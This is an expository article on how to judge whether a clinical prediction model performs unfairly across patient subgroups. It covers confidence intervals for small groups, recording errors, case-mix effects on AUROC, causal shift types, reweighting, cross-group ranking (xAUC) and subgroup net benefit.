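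The safeguards in these methods are weakest for the smallest groups. Miller and colleagues compare the evaluation model with a smoothed histogram of the subgroup's own scores, but a histogram of a dozen scores predicts new ones badly, so a wrong evaluation model could easily pass. Herlihy and colleagues give every subgroup its own indicator. If the rest of the regression stays fixed, the lasso uses that indicator only when the subgroup's estimate differs from the prediction by more than $\lambda\sigma_a^2/2$. This threshold is inversely proportional to group size, so if it is 1 point for a group with 388 events, it is 32 points for a group with 12. The good coverage of Herlihy and colleagues' method is also an average over all 32 subgroups, which could conceal poor coverage in a few unusual ones.

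Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, ran simulations based on radon measurements from 82 Minnesota counties. Standard pooled intervals had 95% coverage on average, but coverage ranged from about 91% in counties far from the overall mean to 98% in those near it.

Yu and Hoff's alternative uses data from other groups and still has 95% coverage in each group. A 95% confidence interval contains every candidate value that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The usual test splits its 5% equally between results that are too high and results that are too low, but Yu and Hoff split it unevenly. For a candidate value far below the average of the other groups, their test assigns most of the 5% to high results, so it rejects that value more readily when the group's data lie near the average. This makes the interval shorter for typical groups and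 longer for unusual ones. Coverage stays at 95% because every candidate value is still tested at the 5% level and the evaluator chooses the split using only the other groups' data.

In the radon simulations, the ordinary intervals had an average width of 2.28, compared with 1.61 for the standard pooled intervals and 1.60 for Yu and Hoff's, so keeping coverage constant did not widen the pooled intervals on average. However, the coverage guarantee assumes that measurements follow a bell curve, and results from 12 patients whom a model either flagged or missed are far from that.

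An evaluator who pools sensitivities should therefore report the subgroup's own interval beside the pooled one. If the model detected 9 of 12 events in the subgroup, its own interval would be 47% to 91%, and the pooled interval would be 70% to 88%. Only the wider interval shows that the model might miss half of the subgroup's events.

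## If a gap is real, does it show that the model is unfair?

With enough patients, the interval for a gap can be narrow and far from zero, which rules out sampling noise as the explanation. But the interval only shows how much the gap would vary with other patients drawn from the same hospitals in the same way, with outcomes and demographics recorded by the same staff. If those records are wrong, or the test set includes the wrong patients, every resample has the same fault.

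### Errors that more patients don't remove

Recorded outcomes can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm that treated healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs and therefore underpredicted risk for African Americans. Testing the algorithm against costs would not reveal this, because the test data would contain the same error.

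In the invented subgroup, the model flagged 9 of 12 recorded events. If another 8 patients had the event but were never diagnosed, and the model flagged 2 of them, its true sensitivity was 11/20, or 55%, not the measured 75%. Those 2 patients would be counted as false alarms. Adding more patients with similarly incomplete records would narrow the confidence interval, but it would still be centered near the wrong value.

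Demographic data can also be missing or wrong. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had no ethnicity information for 9.9% of their 166,088 test patients, and 16.1% were in a catch-all category of "other" races. Wrong entries distort results most in small groups. If staff misrecorded just 1% of the 4,850 other patients in the invented test set as members of the subgroup, those 49 people would make up a quarter of the recorded subgroup. A true sensitivity of 60% in the subgroup and 80% elsewhere would then appear to be 65% and 80%.

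Unrepresentative recruitment can distort calibration in a way that the data can't reveal. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) simulate a dataset that includes 80% of the people without the event from each group, but 50% of the people with the event from one group and only 25% from the other. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the event rate in the dataset is then 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model fitted to these data would look well calibrated for both groups in a test set selected the same way, but in practice it would underestimate everyone's risk, especially in the second group. Its measured sensitivity would still be right, because selection is random among people with the event in each group. If selection depended only on the recorded predictors or on group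 membership, the best possible model using the predictors and group membership would stay calibrated.

Performance also changes between places and over time. Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* explains that models need testing in other settings, such as hospitals in other countries, to reveal this variation. *KAISEN* warns that gaps can widen after a hospital starts using a model, as its patients and coding practices change. It also points out that an audit may find nothing because there is no disparity, because the auditors examined the wrong features or because the subgroup was too small. A confidence interval helps only with the last of these.

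### A gap between two groups with perfect predictions

Even with flawless data, a real gap doesn't have to come from worse predictions. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and every predicted risk is exactly right. In group A, half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 50% risk. In group B, half have a 20% risk and half have a 35% risk. Each group has 275 events, a rate of 27.5%.

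In group A, 250 of the events occur in high-risk patients and 25 in low-risk patients. Of the 725 patients without the event, 250 are high-risk and 475 are low-risk. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUROC}_A=\frac{250\times475+\tfrac12\,(250\times250+25\times475)}{275\times725}=0.78.$$

The same calculation for group B gives

$$\text{AUROC}_B=\frac{175\times400+\tfrac12\,(175\times325+100\times400)}{275\times725}=0.59.$$

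With 100,000 patients in each group, the 95% interval for this gap would be about 0.184 to 0.192. The gap is real, but it comes entirely from case mix, the distribution of characteristics and underlying risk within each group. Group B's patients resemble each other more, which makes them harder to rank. AUROC depends on how widely the risks are spread, although Sutariya and Petersen are correct that it does not depend on the event rate.

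| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Sensitivity at a 30% threshold | 91% | 64% |
| False positive rate at a 30% threshold | 34% | 45% |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 91% | 100% |

The gap in sensitivity even changes direction with the threshold, because at 10% the model flags everyone in group B.

Subgroups defined by something closely related to risk, such as age, are especially likely to have a narrow spread of risk. *Analyses within risk strata overestimate gain in discrimination* describes a related case, in which discrimination was worse within every risk stratum than in the population as a whole.

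An evaluator can check whether case mix explains a low AUROC by comparing the measured value with the AUROC that the group would have if its predicted risks were correct. This expected AUROC can be found by simulating outcomes from the predicted risks, as in the check on calibration error, and is 0.59 for group B. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) uses a similar comparison. If the measured value is far below the expected one, the paper treats the gap as genuine underperformance. If the two agree and the patients have nearly identical data and predicted risks, it attributes the low AUROC to the sample and says that refitting the model with the same predictors won't help.

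The requirement of nearly identical data matters because a model that predicted 27.5% for everyone in group A would pass the comparison. Its expected and measured AUROCs would both be 0.5, even though it would not distinguish patients with a 5% risk from those with a 50% risk.

### Which metrics should differ even for the best model

Pfohl and colleagues generalise this argument. Their best possible model predicts the true event rate among people with the same recorded data. They draw each prediction task as a causal graph, whose arrows show what influences what. The recorded data influence the outcome in some tasks, as when high blood pressure leads to a stroke, while in others the outcome influences the data, as when a tumour casts a shadow on a scan. The table shows what must be true, under each graph, of the best model that doesn't use group membership (the examples are illustrations).

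| Difference between groups | Example | Equally well calibrated? | Equal sensitivity and false positive rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | one group is older, but people with the same data have the same risk | yes | no |
| Outcome shift | people with the same data have different risks, because one group breathes dirtier air | no | no |
| Label shift | a disease is more common in one group, but looks the same on a scan | no | yes |
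| Presentation shift | a disease is equally common in both groups, but causes different symptoms | no | no |

If the best model uses group membership, it is well calibrated for every group in all four settings, but its sensitivity may still differ between groups in any of them. Groups A and B are a case of covariate shift. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) similarly argues that changes in case mix affect discrimination and calibration differently in prognosis and diagnosis.

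Better predictions can also create a gap. In Pfohl and colleagues' label shift simulation, half of one group and a tenth of the other have the event. Their settings imply the following results for the best models at a threshold of 50%:

| | Group with a 50% event rate | Group with a 10% event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group membership not used | 72% | 72% |
| Sensitivity, group membership used | 84% | 46% |
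| Patients misclassified, group membership not used | 18% | 10% |
| Patients misclassified, group membership used | 16% | 7% |

Using group membership reduces mistakes in both groups but also creates a 38-point gap in sensitivity between them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to raise a false alarm. If missing one is much worse, the threshold should have been lower than 50%.

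For each setting, Pfohl and colleagues trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on 20,000. The results generally agreed with the theory. Adding group membership improved predictions except under covariate shift or when the groups' data barely overlapped.

They then divided people in Californian census data by race and ethnicity, and predicted who earns more than $50,000 and who has public health insurance. For income, the recorded data explained much of the difference in performance between groups. For insurance, the data explained little of the difference, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. The experiment can test whether people with the same records have the same outcomes, but it can't show why outcomes differ, because nobody knows the true causal graph for these data.

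### Weighting patients to adjust for case mix

To separate case mix from other causes, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's performance with that of the whole test set, weighted to resemble the group. The evaluator chooses a control variable $V$, such as age, and gives each patient $i$ a weight $w_i$ equal to the probability that someone with that value of $V$ belongs to group $a$. If $m_i$ is the patient's contribution to the metric, the adjusted gap is

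$$T_a=\text{performance in group }a-\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For sensitivity, the sum covers only patients with the event.

Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 90% in patients over 65 and 60% in younger patients, regardless of group. In the invented test set, patients over 65 account for two thirds of the larger group's events, which gives that group a sensitivity of 80%. They account for only half of the subgroup's events, which gives it a sensitivity of 75%. If we weight the whole test set to match the subgroup's ages, its sensitivity is also 75%, so age explains the entire gap.

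Adjusting the gap for all the recorded data tests whether case mix explains it, provided the model doesn't use group membership. Controlling for the predicted risk instead tests whether patients with the same predicted risk have the same event rate in every group.

Weighting in this direction leaves the subgroup's 12 events as they are, so its standard error stays at about 12 points. An adjusted gap close to zero is then weak evidence that age explains anything. Weighting the subgroup to resemble the whole population is worse, because a few patients may have to stand in for many. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, is roughly

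$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If patients over 65 make up two thirds of the population but have 6 of the 12 events, each older patient gets a weight of 1.33 and each younger one 0.67, and the effective number of events is 10.8. If only 2 of the 12 events are in patients over 65, the weights are 4 and 0.4, and the effective number falls to 4.3. The standard error for a sensitivity of 80% is then 19 points, compared with 11.5 without weighting, because the two older patients carry two thirds of the total weight.

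Pfohl and colleagues prefer their direction partly because it avoids such extreme weights. They computed percentile bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples, keeping each person's weight fixed. That seems harmless with 20,000 simulated people, but with 150 patients in the subgroup the weights are noisy estimates, so the evaluator should recompute them in each resample.

When two groups barely overlap in risk, the method counts almost any gap between them as explained, however good or bad the model is. If no one in group B has the same risk as anyone in group A, weighting the combined data to resemble group B gives all the weight to group B's own patients, so the adjusted gap must be zero.

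### Ranking patients from different groups

A subgroup's AUROC compares only patients within that subgroup, but hospitals often have to rank all patients together, for instance to decide who sees a specialist first. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) therefore studies the xAUC, the chance that a patient from group $a$ who has the event gets a higher predicted risk than a patient from group $b$ who doesn't.

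The overall AUROC can't be rebuilt from the subgroups' own values because it includes these cross-group pairs. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* notes that AUROC doesn't add up over patients but does add up over pairs. With $\pi_{ab}$ for the share of pairs in which the patient with the event is from $a$ and the other is from $b$,

$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_a\sum_b\pi_{ab}\,\text{xAUC}_{ab}.$$

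*Towards Fair Predictions* proves the equivalent result for the concordance index, which measures how often, in a pair of patients, the one who has the event first has the higher predicted risk. The index can include patients who left the study before having an event, as long as it is clear which patient in the pair had the event first.

| Patient with the event | Patient without the event | AUROC or xAUC |
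|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 0.78 |
| Group B | Group B | 0.59 |
| Group A | Group B | 0.91 |
| Group B | Group A | 0.66 |

The four values average 0.74, which is the overall AUROC, whereas the two within-group values average 0.69. In the invented test set, only 0.09% of all pairs are within the subgroup, so the subgroup's AUROC has almost no effect on the overall AUROC.

Cross-group comparisons can reveal harm that a subgroup's AUROC can't. If a model halved every predicted risk in group B, the group's AUROC would still be 0.59, but at a 30% threshold the model would flag nobody in it. However, case mix also affects the xAUC, whose values of 0.91 and 0.66 differ even though the predictions are perfect. *Towards Fair Predictions* defines a model as fair if people with comparable clinical need have comparable chances of being correctly prioritised, and it defines need by what later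 happens to them. Group B is at a disadvantage by that standard, but not if need means the risk that could be known at the time of the decision.

With ten groups, an evaluator would have to read 100 of these values. Wang, Hong and colleagues propose one value per group, calculated from all pairs that include at least one of its members. They tested it on PREVENT, an equation for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using both the concordance index, which takes the timing of events into account, and AUROC, which does not.

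| Group | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group-level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Wang, Hong and colleagues conclude that the group-level values show disparities that the within-group values don't. But the two group-level columns contradict each other. PREVENT appears to rank Asian patients most accurately of the three racial groups by one measure and least accurately by the other, although the within-group columns nearly agree. The researchers don't explain the reversal. Perhaps one calculation counted only pairs in which the group's member had the event first, and the other only pairs in which the member had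 it later or not at all. A group with low predicted risks would then score badly on the first and well on the second. This is a guess, since the published definitions include both kinds of pair, but the table is poor evidence of unfairness until someone explains the contradiction.

They report these values without intervals and warn that the values are highly uncertain for small groups, even in a large dataset. For the invented subgroup, the group-level AUROC would be more precise than the within-group AUROC, with a standard error of about 0.04 compared with 0.08, but half of the relevant pairs would still depend on the same 12 patients.

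### Why a gap can matter whatever its cause

At a 30% threshold, the perfectly calibrated model misses 9 of every 100 events in group A and 36 of every 100 in group B. Case mix explains the difference, but the patients in group B still get less from the model. Net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true positives after weighting them by the odds of the threshold $t$, shows how much less:

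$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The model's net benefit is equivalent to finding 143 patients with the event per 1,000 in group A and 36 per 1,000 in group B, with no false alarms.

THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* recommends judging a model by what each group gains from it. It warns that attempts to equalise performance often make a model worse for the groups it served well. For example, degrading group A's predictions until its AUROC fell to 0.59 would close the gap without helping anyone.

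Measuring benefit separately in each group can also reveal harm. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) compares using SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk model, with treating everyone. At a 3% threshold, using the model increases benefit by 3.45 per 1,000 women but reduces it by 1.60 per 1,000 men. With equal numbers of women and men, the average is a gain of about 0.9 per 1,000, which hides the loss among men. The threshold was picked to illustrate the problem, and the paper notes that a well-calibrated model shouldn't do worse than treating everyone, so recalibration might remove the loss.

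Adjusting for case mix can also hide a harm. *KAISEN* notes that health records reflect access to care as well as health. If a group's patients see doctors less often, their records give the model less information. An evaluator who controls for the number of past visits might then find no gap and conclude that the model is fair, even though it misses these patients because of their poor access to care. Poor access could also make a group look like group B, with everyone's predicted risk in a narrow range because nobody ordered the tests that would distinguish the patients from one another.

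Pfohl and colleagues also warn that controlling for age can't show whether a model is badly fitted or older patients are hard to predict. If a model works badly for everyone over 75 because its developers had data on few such patients, and most of a subgroup is over 75, the adjustment still removes the subgroup's gap.

Evaluators should therefore publish the unadjusted gap next to the adjusted one and explain why they controlled for each variable. The unadjusted gap shows how much the model's performance differs between the groups, and the adjusted one helps developers decide what to do about it. Refitting might fix the model for people over 75, but improving it for group B would require new information about those patients, such as the result of another test.
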